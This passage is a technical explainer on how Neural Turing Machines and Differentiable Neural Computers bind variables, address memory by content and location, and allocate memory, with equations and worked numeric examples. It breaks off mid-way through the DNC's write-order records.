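# Neural Turing Machines, Differentiable Neural Computers and Neural Symbolic Machines: symbol manipulation in neural networks

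## Symbols, variables and the range from neural to symbolic designs

Neural Turing Machines, Differentiable Neural Computers and Neural Symbolic Machines are neural networks with some features of an ordinary computer program. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. A program stores values under names, looks them up when needed, and applies the same instructions whatever the values are. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the first two systems, in 2014 and 2016, by giving a network an external memory matrix, which is a table of numbers that the network reads and writes by weighted averages. In a Neural Symbolic Machine, the network writes a short program, and ordinary software called an interpreter executes it. All three systems are meant to learn a procedure from examples that will also work on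 new values and, ideally, on longer inputs.

### What symbol manipulation means

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), define symbolic systems as those that manipulate discrete items a person can interpret. Neural networks count as sub-symbolic because their knowledge is spread across numeric weights. Manipulating symbols involves at least three abilities, and two lines of Python are enough to show each.

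Variable binding means temporarily attaching a value to a name or slot, so that one procedure works on any value:

```python
x, y = 3, 4
print(x * y)
```

The second line contains neither a 3 nor a 4, so it still works if the first line uses 17 and 250 instead. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) uses the same multiplication to explain why a memory needs addresses. A variable can hold any content, but the procedure must still be able to find it.

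One stored item can also point to another:

```python
next_stop = {"Victoria": "Green Park", "Green Park": "Oxford Circus"}
print(next_stop[next_stop["Victoria"]])
```

The inner lookup returns Green Park, and the outer lookup uses that answer as its address and returns Oxford Circus. Tasks involving maps and family trees depend on such chains of lookups. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer, includes both kinds of task among its tests.

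Finally, a rule can apply whatever the length of the input:

```python
for item in items:
    print(item)
```

This can copy a list of three items or three million. Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training, as when a network learns to copy from short lists and then copies longer ones correctly.

### How a network learns and what it can hold

Training usually works by gradient descent. A formula scores how wrong the network's output is, and calculus shows how a tiny change in each weight would affect that score. The procedure then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats these steps, often millions of times. Every operation between the weights and the score therefore has to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input must produce a small change in its output, at a rate the procedure can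 calculate.

Looking something up in a computer's memory does not meet this requirement. Suppose one location holds 3 and another holds 4, and the network gives them scores of 2.0 and 1.0. With discrete access, the system reads the location with the higher score, so the answer is 3. Raising the second score to 1.01 doesn't change the answer, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the scores in training. Once the second score passes 2.0, the answer jumps to 4.

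Soft access avoids the jump by reading both locations at once, in proportion to a weighting, a list of non-negative numbers with one entry per location. The usual way to turn scores into a weighting is the softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of location $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the read returns 3.269. Raising the second score to 1.01 moves the result to 3.271, so there is a slope that training can follow. The drawback is that 3.269 is not one of the stored values. Multiplying both scores by ten brings the result within 0.0001 of 3, but it also makes the slope nearly vanish.

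Learning to use information from many steps earlier is a separate difficulty. A recurrent network takes its input one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next, so the same weights can process a sequence of any length. For the network to learn that an early item matters much later, the training signal has to travel back through all the steps between, and in a simple recurrent network each step multiplies the signal by some factor. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger.

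In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM) to deal with this. Graves and colleagues reduce its central idea to one equation:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + g(\text{context})\, i(t)$$

The old content $x(t)$ carries over to the next step with a factor of exactly 1. The gate $g$, which the network computes from the current context, controls how much of the new input $i(t)$ enters. The cell keeps its content for as long as the gate is zero.

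An LSTM still has no memory addresses. It has a fixed number of cells, each with its own connections, so a procedure that the network learns for the content of one cell does not automatically apply to another. Graves and colleagues (2016) call this mixing of memory and computation a major liability, because the network cannot allocate new storage when a task requires more.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

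In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, or "connectionist" models, lacked the structure that thought requires. Their simplest example compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. This rule applies to any conjunction, however complicated its parts, because it depends only on the form. The network has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". The first node does not contain the second, even though its label contains an A, so inferring C from "C&D" requires separate nodes and a separate connection.

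The binding problem arises when a network has to represent two facts together. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on features for John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating and Sally as patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same set. More specific features, such as one for an agent who loves Mary, could distinguish the two sentences, but then the number of features approaches the number of possible sentences.

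Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a neural network, unlike a Turing machine, cannot gain memory without becoming a different machine. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, and these rules stay the same when tape is added. Adding units to a network, however, changes its connections. When Graves and colleagues summarised the paper in 2014, they narrowed this argument to the claim that networks with fixed-length inputs cannot process variable-length structures. Recurrent networks largely overcome that limitation by taking items one at a time. The original objection about expandable memory is harder to answer, but the Differentiable Neural Computer addresses it more directly, since its users can enlarge the memory after training without retraining the network.

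Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, thought the premise was unfair to networks and pointed to numerous existing attempts to represent structure in them. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had already conceded that a network could implement a Turing machine and so acquire structured symbols. They held that the symbols would then be the theory of the mind and the network only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* puts the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory either fails to explain why thoughts come in systematic families, or explains it by implementing a symbol system and so offers no alternative to one. The dilemma matters a great deal in psychology, but much less to someone who wants a machine that works, because a network that learned to implement a symbol system would then be a success.

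### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990) gave the most precise early answer in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method represents both the slots of a structure (roles) and their contents (fillers) as vectors, or lists of numbers. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, then adds up the bindings to represent the whole structure.

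An invented example shows that this preserves who did what. In "Mary spoke to John", suppose the speaker role is (1, 1), the listener role is (1, −1), Mary is (1, 2) and John is (3, 1). Binding Mary to the speaker role gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Binding John to the listener role gives rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Their sum has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and every number in it combines values from both people. The speaker can be recovered by multiplying each row by the speaker role entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together are Mary's vector. "John spoke to Mary" produces a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1).

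Smolensky proved that fillers can be recovered exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. With two-number vectors like these, at most two roles can be independent. Beyond that limit, the recovered fillers begin to mix together, a gradual failure that he called graceful saturation. A filler can also serve as a role in another binding, which provides a form of pointing.

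The two-sentence problem remains if roles are simply positions. Smolensky observes that adding the pair *ab* to the pair *cd* then gives the same result as adding *ad* to *cb*, the same confusion as in the example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. His remedy is to use richer roles, such as "stands just before *b*", or roles that are themselves products of vectors. Richer roles need more units. For example, a product of three vectors of ten numbers each takes 1,000.

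The reply therefore shows that networks can *represent* bindings, but it shows much less about learning to use them. Smolensky notes in his shorter account, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, that the analyst, and not necessarily the network, carries out the step-by-step construction of complex representations. The Neural Turing Machine uses the same algebra but learns to use the bindings through training. Its write operation adds the product of a weighting and a content vector to the memory matrix, so the weighting corresponds to Smolensky's role vector. A trained network, the controller, produces both vectors. Smolensky considered registers, separate slots each holding one value, unnatural in a network, but a Neural Turing Machine whose weighting settles on a single row has something very close to a register.

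### What a recurrent network can compute and what training finds

In one sense, recurrent networks never needed an external memory. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that a finite network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), they reduced this to about 1,000 units, with rational numbers as weights and a running time proportional to that of the Turing machine.

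Constructions of this kind simulate an endless tape with a finite network by storing a whole stack of symbols in the digits of one unit's value. In decimal notation, for example, 0.731 can represent a stack with 7 on top. Dividing by ten and adding 0.5 pushes a 5 onto the stack, giving 0.5731. Multiplying by ten and subtracting 5 removes it. Two such stacks, one for each side of the current position, make a tape. But the number of digits grows with the amount of stored data, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only about seven decimal digits, so on real hardware each stack would run out of room after about seven symbols.

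Precision aside, the theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never reach them. It starts from random weights and follows the local slope of the error on a finite set of examples, and that slope need not lead to the construction in the proof. Very different weights can also fit the same examples. A network trained to copy lists of up to 20 items gets the same training score whether it has learned a true loop or a procedure that fails at item 21. Graves and colleagues note that recurrent networks can simulate arbitrary procedures "*if* properly wired". In *Neural-symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) find the same weakness in the wider theory relating networks to symbolic systems, where almost all the equivalence results prove existence without giving a method of construction.

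Experiments also provide evidence of the gap. On a task of following paths through random graphs, the best LSTM that Graves and colleagues found in an extensive search averaged 37% accuracy on the first and easiest level after almost two million examples. A Differentiable Neural Computer averaged 98.8% on the final level after about one million. This suggests that building in a memory makes some procedures far easier to learn, though the failed search does not prove that no LSTM would succeed.

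### Three questions about a design

Designers deciding how much to build in may find it helpful to ask whether the stored values, the addresses and the operations are each continuous or discrete. A continuous quantity here is one that can change by small amounts, so that gradients can pass through it.

| System | Stored values | Addresses | Operations | Source of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
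| Plain LSTM | Continuous | None; fixed cells | Continuous | Trained weights |
| Neural Turing Machine | Continuous | Continuous: weightings by content and position | Continuous | Trained weights |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | Continuous | Continuous: weightings by content, order of writing and free space | Continuous | Trained weights |
| Neural Symbolic Machine | Discrete data in the interpreter | Discrete variable names, which the network selects | Discrete functions | A program that a trained network writes |
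| Hand-written program | Discrete | Discrete | Discrete | A programmer |

The largest break in the table is between the third and fourth rows. Gradients can pass through the entire computation in the designs above it, but errors can also occur, such as the 3.269 that nobody stored. Below it, a lookup returns exactly what the program stored, and a person can read the program. The Neural Symbolic Machine is harder to train, however, because no gradient passes through the interpreter. A symbolic form also does not guarantee that people will understand a program or rule set, since comprehension also depends on its size and presentation, as Stan and colleagues point out. The break is less sharp in practice than in the table, because a trained Neural Turing Machine may put nearly all of a weighting on one location and then behave almost discretely.

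Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, divides the field differently, by how neural and symbolic modules fit together. Stan and colleagues describe six patterns in this classification. In "Symbolic[Neuro]", a symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine, as when a game-playing search uses a network to evaluate a position. In "Neuro | Symbolic", a network turns its input into symbols and passes them to a symbolic reasoner. In "Neuro[Symbolic]", the network calls the reasoner on demand. A Neural Symbolic Machine falls somewhere between the last two, because its interpreter runs parts of the program while the network is still writing the rest. The Neural Turing Machine fits Kautz's scheme poorly because it has no symbolic module. Anything in it that resembles a symbol has to come from how the controller learns to use its memory.

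## How a Neural Turing Machine reads, writes and addresses its memory

At each time step, a Neural Turing Machine's controller receives the current input and the vectors that the read heads read from memory at the previous step. It then outputs numbers that control the heads. Each head turns its share of these numbers into a weighting over the memory's locations. The write heads change the memory, the read heads read from the changed memory, and the machine combines the vectors they read with the controller's state to produce an output. In every 2014 experiment, the memory matrix had 128 locations, each a row of 20 numbers.

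Graves and colleagues published the equations for the memory but no code, and the equations leave some choices open. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) lists several, including the memory's starting contents, the starting weightings and the functions that keep the controller's outputs within their permitted ranges. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) uses the same functions and gives the whole step in the order just described.

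### What the controller puts out

Every head needs five things from the controller, and a write head needs an erase vector and an add vector as well.

| Output | Permitted values | Function that enforces them | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key $\mathbf{k}$ | 20 numbers between −1 and 1 | tanh | The content to look for |
| Key strength $\beta$ | Above 0 | softplus | How narrowly to focus on the best match |
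| Gate $g$ | Between 0 and 1 | sigmoid | The mix of content lookup and previous weighting |
| Shift weighting $\mathbf{s}$ | Three positive numbers adding up to 1 | softmax | Moving back, staying or moving forward |
| Sharpening exponent $\gamma$ | Above 1 | 1 + softplus | How far to concentrate the final weighting |
| Erase vector $\mathbf{e}$ (write heads) | 20 numbers between 0 and 1 | sigmoid | What to remove |
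| Add vector $\mathbf{a}$ (write heads) | 20 numbers between −1 and 1 | tanh | What to put in |

The controller's raw outputs can be any numbers, and these functions map them into the required ranges. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1, and tanh is a similar curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. All these functions are smooth, so gradients pass through, but none quite reaches its limits. A gate can reach 0.9999 but not 1, and a softmax always leaves a little weight on every direction of movement.

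With three allowed shifts, a read head takes 26 numbers and a write head takes 66. Neither figure depends on how many locations the memory has, because no output refers to a location by its number. Faria and Candido Junior could therefore give trained machines a larger memory before testing them on longer inputs.

### Reading and writing with a given weighting

Reading is the simplest operation. Suppose a head already has its weighting $\mathbf{w}_t$ for time step $t$, and let $\mathbf{M}_t(i)$ be the row of numbers at location $i$. The read vector is

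$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,\mathbf{M}_t(i)$$

The head multiplies each row by its weight and adds the results. If all the weight is on row 5, the result is row 5. The equation contains only multiplication and addition, so its slopes are simple. A small increase in the weight on row $i$ changes the read vector by that increase times the row's contents. A small increase in one of the row's numbers changes the corresponding number in the read vector by $w_t(i)$ times that increase. Training can use the first slope to change where the machine reads and the second to change what it stored there earlier.

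Olah and Carter (2016) point out in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* that every head accesses every memory location at every step, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the memory.

A write has two parts, an erasure and then an addition:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{M}}_t(i) = \mathbf{M}_{t-1}(i)\,[\mathbf{1} - w_t(i)\,\mathbf{e}_t]$$

$$\mathbf{M}_t(i) = \tilde{\mathbf{M}}_t(i) + w_t(i)\,\mathbf{a}_t$$

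Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones and the multiplication is entry by entry. For example, a row might hold just two numbers, (0.8, −0.4), with an erase vector of (1, 0) and an add vector of (0.3, 0). With a weight of 1, the erasure leaves (0, −0.4) and the addition makes it (0.3, −0.4). The second number stays the same because its erase and add entries are both zero, so a head can edit part of a row without changing the rest. With a weight of 0.5, the erasure leaves (0.4, −0.4) and the addition makes it (0.55, −0.4), which is halfway between the original row and the result with a weight of 1.

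Graves and colleagues modelled the erase and add steps on the gates of an LSTM, which also control forgetting and input separately. With several write heads, all the erasures happen before any additions, and the order of the heads within each stage makes no difference. Collier and Beel pass the add vector through tanh to keep the memory's contents between −1 and 1. This limits each addition but not the total, so a head that adds 0.9 twice without erasing can leave 1.8.

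### Finding a location by its content

Each head builds its weighting in four stages. The first is content-based addressing, which compares the key with every row and gives the most weight to the rows most like it:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t, \mathbf{M}_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t, \mathbf{M}_t(j)])}, \qquad K[\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}] = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

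$K$ is cosine similarity. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The rest of the formula is the softmax function again, with the similarity times the key strength as the score.

Suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and three rows hold (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their similarities to the key are 1, 0.96 and 0. A key strength of 1 gives weights of about 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16, which barely favor the exact match. A strength of 10 leaves the third row almost no weight but still splits the rest 0.60 to 0.40 between the other two. The exact match gets a weight of 0.98 only at a strength of about 100. A larger memory also requires a higher key strength. Among 128 locations, with every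 other row at similarity 0, a perfect match gets about 2% of the weight at strength 1 and 99% at strength 9.4. If the memory doubles to 256 locations, the match gets 98% at that same strength.

Content lookup is useful because the key only has to resemble part of the stored data. If some columns of a row hold a label and the others hold a value, a key with the label and zeros elsewhere can find the row, and the read returns both the label and the value.

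Cosine similarity ignores length, so a key matches the rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) equally well. It is also undefined for a row of zeros, because the formula would divide by zero. Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent this. Collier and Beel start every number in the memory at one millionth. All the rows are then identical, so the first content lookup weights them equally.

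### Keeping, moving and sharpening a weighting

The gate decides how much of the lookup to use. It mixes the content weighting with the weighting that the same head had at the previous step:

$$\mathbf{w}^g_t = g_t\,\mathbf{w}^c_t + (1 - g_t)\,\mathbf{w}_{t-1}$$

A gate near 1 discards the head's previous position, and a gate near 0 discards the lookup. Values in between mix the two, so if the old weighting was on location 5 and the lookup finds location 40, a gate of 0.5 puts half the weight on each. The first step has no previous weighting to mix in, so Collier and Beel learn a starting weighting during training, while Faria and Candido Junior put all the weight on the first location.

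Next comes the shift, which moves the weighting along the memory:

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i - j)$$

$N$ is the number of locations, and $s_t(1)$, $s_t(0)$ and $s_t(-1)$ are the strengths of moving one place forward, staying and moving one place back. The shift divides each location's weight between that location and its two neighbours in those proportions. The memory is circular, so a step forward from the last location leads to the first. The new weighting is a sum of products and changes smoothly, whereas a whole-number move would block gradients just as discrete access does.

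Graves and colleagues also tried a version in which the controller outputs a single number for the shift. A value of 6.7 means a shift of six places with strength 0.3 and seven places with strength 0.7.

The last stage raises every weight to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \tilde{w}_t(k)^{\gamma_t}$$

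$Z_t$ is the sum of the weights after each is raised to the exponent. An exponent of 1 leaves the weights unchanged. A higher exponent favours the largest weight, because small weights shrink proportionally more than large ones under the same power. The result, $\mathbf{w}_t$, is also a smooth function of the weights and the exponent, and the head uses it as the weighting for reading or writing.

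### How a pointer decays and how sharpening repairs it

In ordinary programming, a pointer is a stored address. A weighting concentrated on one location does the same job, and the shift moves it along. However, soft shifts are slightly inexact, and the errors add up. In an example from Graves and colleagues, a weighting is fixed on a single location and the shift has strengths 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After one step, the weighting is spread over the three locations around the starting point, with weights equal to those strengths.

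A second such step spreads the weight over five locations, as 0.01, 0.16, 0.66, 0.16 and 0.01. The centre weight is 0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.1 × 0.1 from each neighbour, which makes 0.66. It falls to 0.49 after four steps and 0.29 after ten.

Whether this matters depends on what the memory holds. Suppose the location at the centre stores a 1, all the others store 0, and the machine rounds each value it reads to the nearest whole number. The read returns 0.8 after one step and 0.66 after two, and both round to 1. After four steps it returns 0.49, which incorrectly rounds to 0.

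Sharpening the first result with an exponent of 3 undoes nearly all the blurring. The cubes of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 are 0.001, 0.512 and 0.001, which add up to 0.514, and 0.512 divided by 0.514 is about 0.996. If the head shifts and sharpens at every step, the centre weight stays at about 0.996 indefinitely. If it makes ten shifts and sharpens only once at the end, the same exponent brings the centre weight back to just 0.53, so the head needs to sharpen as it shifts.

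The errors can also displace a pointer. If a head should advance one location per step but its shift puts 0.9 on advancing and 0.1 on staying, then after twenty unsharpened steps its average position is 18 locations along instead of 20. Sharpening at each step with an exponent of 3 would raise the 0.9 to 0.999 and nearly remove the lag. But sharpening strengthens the largest weight even when it is on the wrong location. If the shift puts 0.55 on staying and 0.45 on advancing, an exponent of 3 changes these to 0.65 and 0.35. If the two weights are exactly equal, no exponent can separate them.

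The formula can also fail in 32-bit arithmetic. If a weighting is spread evenly over 128 locations and the exponent is 22, every weight becomes $2^{-154}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and is rounded to zero. The rescaling then divides zero by zero. Faria and Candido Junior avoid this by doing the same calculation with logarithms.

One simplified version of the machine replaces sharpening with a cut-off. After training, it sets any shift strength below a chosen threshold to zero and recomputes the softmax over the rest. With a threshold of 0.15, shift strengths of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would become 0, 1 and 0, so the pointer would not blur. The stated reason for the cut-off is that tiny shift strengths are mostly a by-product of the softmax, which cannot output exact zeros.

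Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, think the fault is in the shift itself. The head of a real Turing machine can stay exactly in place, and it can undo any move by moving back. A soft shift generally has no inverse. If a head moves forward with strength 0.9 and stays with strength 0.1, then does the same backward, 0.82 of the weight is back at the start and 0.09 is on each side, so moving back blurs the pointer a second time. Yang and Rush propose storing items at points on a plane or a sphere and moving the head as a single point. On the plane, adding a vector moves the head, and subtracting the same vector brings it back exactly. Reads still average over nearby items, but the head's position doesn't blur.

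### Why arithmetic needs addresses that do not depend on content

The machine needs shifting and sharpening because content lookup alone isn't enough. Graves and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x, y) = x \times y$, which has to work for any two values. A controller could store $x$ and $y$ in separate places, fetch them both and multiply them. But to fetch $x$ by its content, it would need a key that resembles the value of $x$, which is what it is trying to find. If $x$ and $y$ are equal, a key made from their values can't distinguish them either. The procedure therefore needs a way to refer to the first number regardless of its value.

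(The example concerns only how to find the two numbers. None of the 2014 tasks involved multiplication.)

A Neural Turing Machine could store a label beside each value and find the value by looking up the label. Graves and colleagues call content-based addressing strictly more general than location-based addressing because a memory row can contain information about its own position. They still included location-based addressing because it proved essential for some kinds of generalisation in their experiments.

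Gulcehre and colleagues later gave each location an address vector, which the machine learns during training and which stays fixed while it runs, and a content vector, which the machine can overwrite. The machine compares the key with both. The researchers describe the 2014 scheme as linear because neighbouring locations are always one step apart, whereas learned address vectors let the machine move through memory in other patterns.

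Together, the gate and the shift allow three ways of addressing:

- With the gate near 1 and no shift, the head goes straight to the best match for its key. This is like looking up a word in a dictionary.
- With the gate near 1 and a shift, the head finds a match and then moves to a location beside it. A program does something similar when it finds the start of a list and takes the next item. The target can hold anything, since only the location next to it has to be recognisable.
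- With the gate near 0 and a shift, the head ignores content and moves on from its last position, like a loop that adds 1 to a counter. The machines that learned to copy sequences relied on this way of stepping through memory.

In all three, position is relative, because a Neural Turing Machine cannot fetch the contents of location 17 by number as an ordinary computer can. Its weightings come either from a content match or from the head's previous position. To return to the start of a long list, it must either step all the way back or match content stored there.

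### In what sense a location is a variable

Graves and colleagues connect their design with what the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley called "rapidly-created variables", data that a system binds to memory slots on the spot. They give the example of a computer that puts 3 and 4 into registers and adds them to make 7. A Neural Turing Machine can do the equivalent by writing a value with a sharply focused weighting and later reading it with the same weighting. The value can change from one run to the next while the controller's weights stay the same. This is variable binding in a fairly full sense, which an LSTM's separate cells do not offer.

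The number of stored vectors the machine can combine at once depends on the controller. A feedforward controller keeps no internal state between steps, so it is limited by its number of read heads. With one read head it can only transform a single vector at each step, and it needs two to combine two vectors. An LSTM controller can hold the first vector while it fetches the second. Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a computer's processor, the memory matrix to its main memory and the LSTM's internal state to the processor's registers. They also note that the feedforward controller has the advantage of being easier to interpret, because a pattern of reads and writes is usually clearer than the internal state of a recurrent network.

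Memory locations act less like variables when the weightings are not sharp. Suppose the memory has two locations, both starting at zero. The machine stores $x = 0.3$ with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then stores $y = 0.4$ with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, using a full erase each time. The first write leaves 0.27 and 0.03 in the two locations, and the second changes them to 0.283 and 0.363. Reading with the first weighting then gives 0.291 for $x$, and reading with the second gives 0.355 for $y$. Their product is about 0.103, but the correct answer is 0.12.

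Memory no longer holds either value, and storing $y$ has altered $x$. In an ordinary program, assigning to one variable leaves another unchanged unless they share an address. Here the two addresses partly overlap, so writing one variable partly overwrites the other. Small errors like this may do no harm when the stored data are bits that the machine can round off, but they are much harder to correct when any value in the range could be the right one.

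Discrete access would remove the blending. Gulcehre and colleagues also built a version of their machine that picks a single location at random during training, using the weighting as probabilities, and always picks the highest-weighted location after training. Each read returns one row, but training needs a different method.

### Three faults in the memory scheme

Even with perfectly sharp weightings, the machine has no system for managing its memory. Graves and colleagues named three faults in their earlier design when they introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer in 2016.

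The write head stores a sequence in consecutive locations by stepping from each location to its neighbour, but nothing reserves those locations, so one sequence can overwrite another. If one list starts at location 1 and another at location 6, writing the first list's sixth item overwrites the start of the second. A single long list can also overwrite its own start, because the memory is circular and a head that passes the last location returns to the first.

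The machine also has no built-in way to free memory for reuse. A write head can erase a row, but the machine does not track which rows are in use. To reuse space on a long input, the controller would have to learn to track this itself, with the same reads and writes that it needs for the task.

Finally, the machine loses the order of its writes when the write head jumps. If it writes to locations 5, 6 and 7 and then uses a content lookup to jump to 40, a read head that steps forward from 7 arrives at 8. The memory has no record that 40 came next unless the controller stored one.

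This last fault makes the overlap harder to avoid. A head that is about to run into another list could jump to an empty part of the memory, but it would then lose the order of its own list, because in this design position determines both where an item is and which item follows it. The Differentiable Neural Computer separates location from order by allocating free locations one at a time and recording the order of writes in a separate table.

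## How a Differentiable Neural Computer allocates memory and records order

A Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) keeps most of the Neural Turing Machine's design. Its controller still finds rows of a memory matrix by comparing a key with their contents, and writes by erasing and then adding. The DNC replaces the location shift and sharpening step with two records kept alongside the memory. One lists how full each location is, and the other is a table of the order in which the write head used the locations.

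The DNC has a single write head, which can write to a free row of memory or to one that matches a key. Each read head can also look up a row by key, or it can move to the row written just after or just before the one it last read. With rows of 64 numbers and four read heads, the controller outputs 471 numbers per step to control the heads. As in the Neural Turing Machine, that figure doesn't depend on how many rows the memory has.

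### Tracking which locations are in use

Every location has a usage between 0 (free) and 1 (full), and all usages start at 0. Writing to a location raises its usage, and reading it can lower it again. For each read head the controller outputs a free gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls whether the machine may reuse what that head has just read. Graves and colleagues first calculate how much of each location to retain:

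$$\psi_t(i) = \prod_{h} \left(1 - f^h_t\, w^h_{t-1}(i)\right)$$

Here $f^h_t$ is the free gate of read head $h$, and $w^h_{t-1}(i)$ is the weight that this head put on location $i$ at the previous step. The new usage is then

$$u_t(i) = \left[u_{t-1}(i) + w^{\text{write}}_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\, w^{\text{write}}_{t-1}(i)\right] \psi_t(i)$$

Suppose a location has a usage of 0.5 and the write head writes to it with weight 0.8. The bracket gives 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.9. The write takes up 80% of the half that was still free, so no number of writes can push usage above 1. If a read head reads the location in the same step with weight 0.9 and its free gate is 1, the retention is 0.1 and the usage falls to 0.09. If the free gate is 0, the usage stays at 0.9, which protects the row from reallocation so the machine can read it again later.

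### Choosing a free location

Ordinary programs often keep a free list, which is a list of the addresses available for new data. The DNC builds a soft version by sorting its locations from the least used to the most used. If $\phi_t(1)$ is the least used location, $\phi_t(2)$ the next and so on, the allocation weighting is

$$a_t(\phi_t(j)) = \left(1 - u_t(\phi_t(j))\right) \prod_{i=1}^{j-1} u_t(\phi_t(i))$$

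The formula hands out a total weight of 1, starting with the emptiest location. Each location takes a share equal to the fraction of it that is free, and the next location takes its share from the remainder. With usages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in locations 1, 2 and 3, the calculation runs as follows:

| Location, in sorted order | Usage | Free fraction | Weight still available | Allocation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
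| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The weights add up to 0.955, and the other 0.045 goes to no location. If even one location is completely free, it gets all the weight. Pérez-Ortiz, in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, gives the example of usages 1, 0, 0.8 and 0.4, where the second location gets a weight of 1. If every usage is 1, every allocation weight is 0, and the machine can't allocate anything until it frees a location.

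This allocation method removes two faults of the Neural Turing Machine. New data goes to a free location anywhere in memory, so a long list doesn't overwrite the data next to it, and the free gates make old locations available again.

The sort, however, is not continuous. Suppose two locations have usages of 0.10 and 0.11 and all the others are full. Their allocation weights are 0.90 and 0.089. If the first usage rises to 0.12, the two locations swap places in the sorted list and their weights jump to 0.097 and 0.89. The DNC is therefore not differentiable everywhere. Graves and colleagues ignore these jumps when they calculate the gradient, because they did not seem to matter for learning. The code that Google (2017) released for the DNC also blocks the gradient from usages back to the write weightings, so training can't adjust an earlier write to leave a different location free later.

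Ben-Ari and Bekker (2017), in *Differentiable Memory Allocation Mechanism For Neural Computing*, replaced the sort with a softmax over the free fractions. This cut the time for a training step on bAbI, the question-answering dataset described below, from 2.02 seconds to 1.15 with no loss of accuracy, and made learning faster and steadier on a small copying task. But the softmax weights always add up to 1, even when the memory is full, so they cannot prevent a write that would damage stored data. And if several locations are equally empty, the softmax spreads the write over all of them, whereas the original formula picks one.

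The write head combines allocation with content lookup:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\text{write}}_t = g^w_t \left[g^a_t\, \mathbf{a}_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, \mathbf{c}_t\right]$$

The allocation gate $g^a_t$ sets the balance between writing to a new location and writing to the row that matches the write key, as given by the weighting $\mathbf{c}_t$. The write gate $g^w_t$ scales the whole write, so a value of 0 leaves the memory unchanged. A Neural Turing Machine has no write gate, and its write weighting always adds up to 1, so it has to set its erase and add vectors to zero to leave the memory unchanged.

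### Recording the order of writes

Allocation can put consecutive items anywhere, so an item's position no longer shows which item comes next. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) describe the aim as a machine that learns to build and follow its own data structures, such as lists and family trees. An ordinary program can keep a list in scattered locations by storing each item with the address of the next. The DNC does something similar in two steps.

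It first keeps a precedence weighting, which records where the most recent write went:

$$\mathbf{p}_t = \left(1 - \sum_i w^{\text{write}}_t(i)\right) \mathbf{p}_{t-1} + \mathbf{w}^{\text{write}}_t$$

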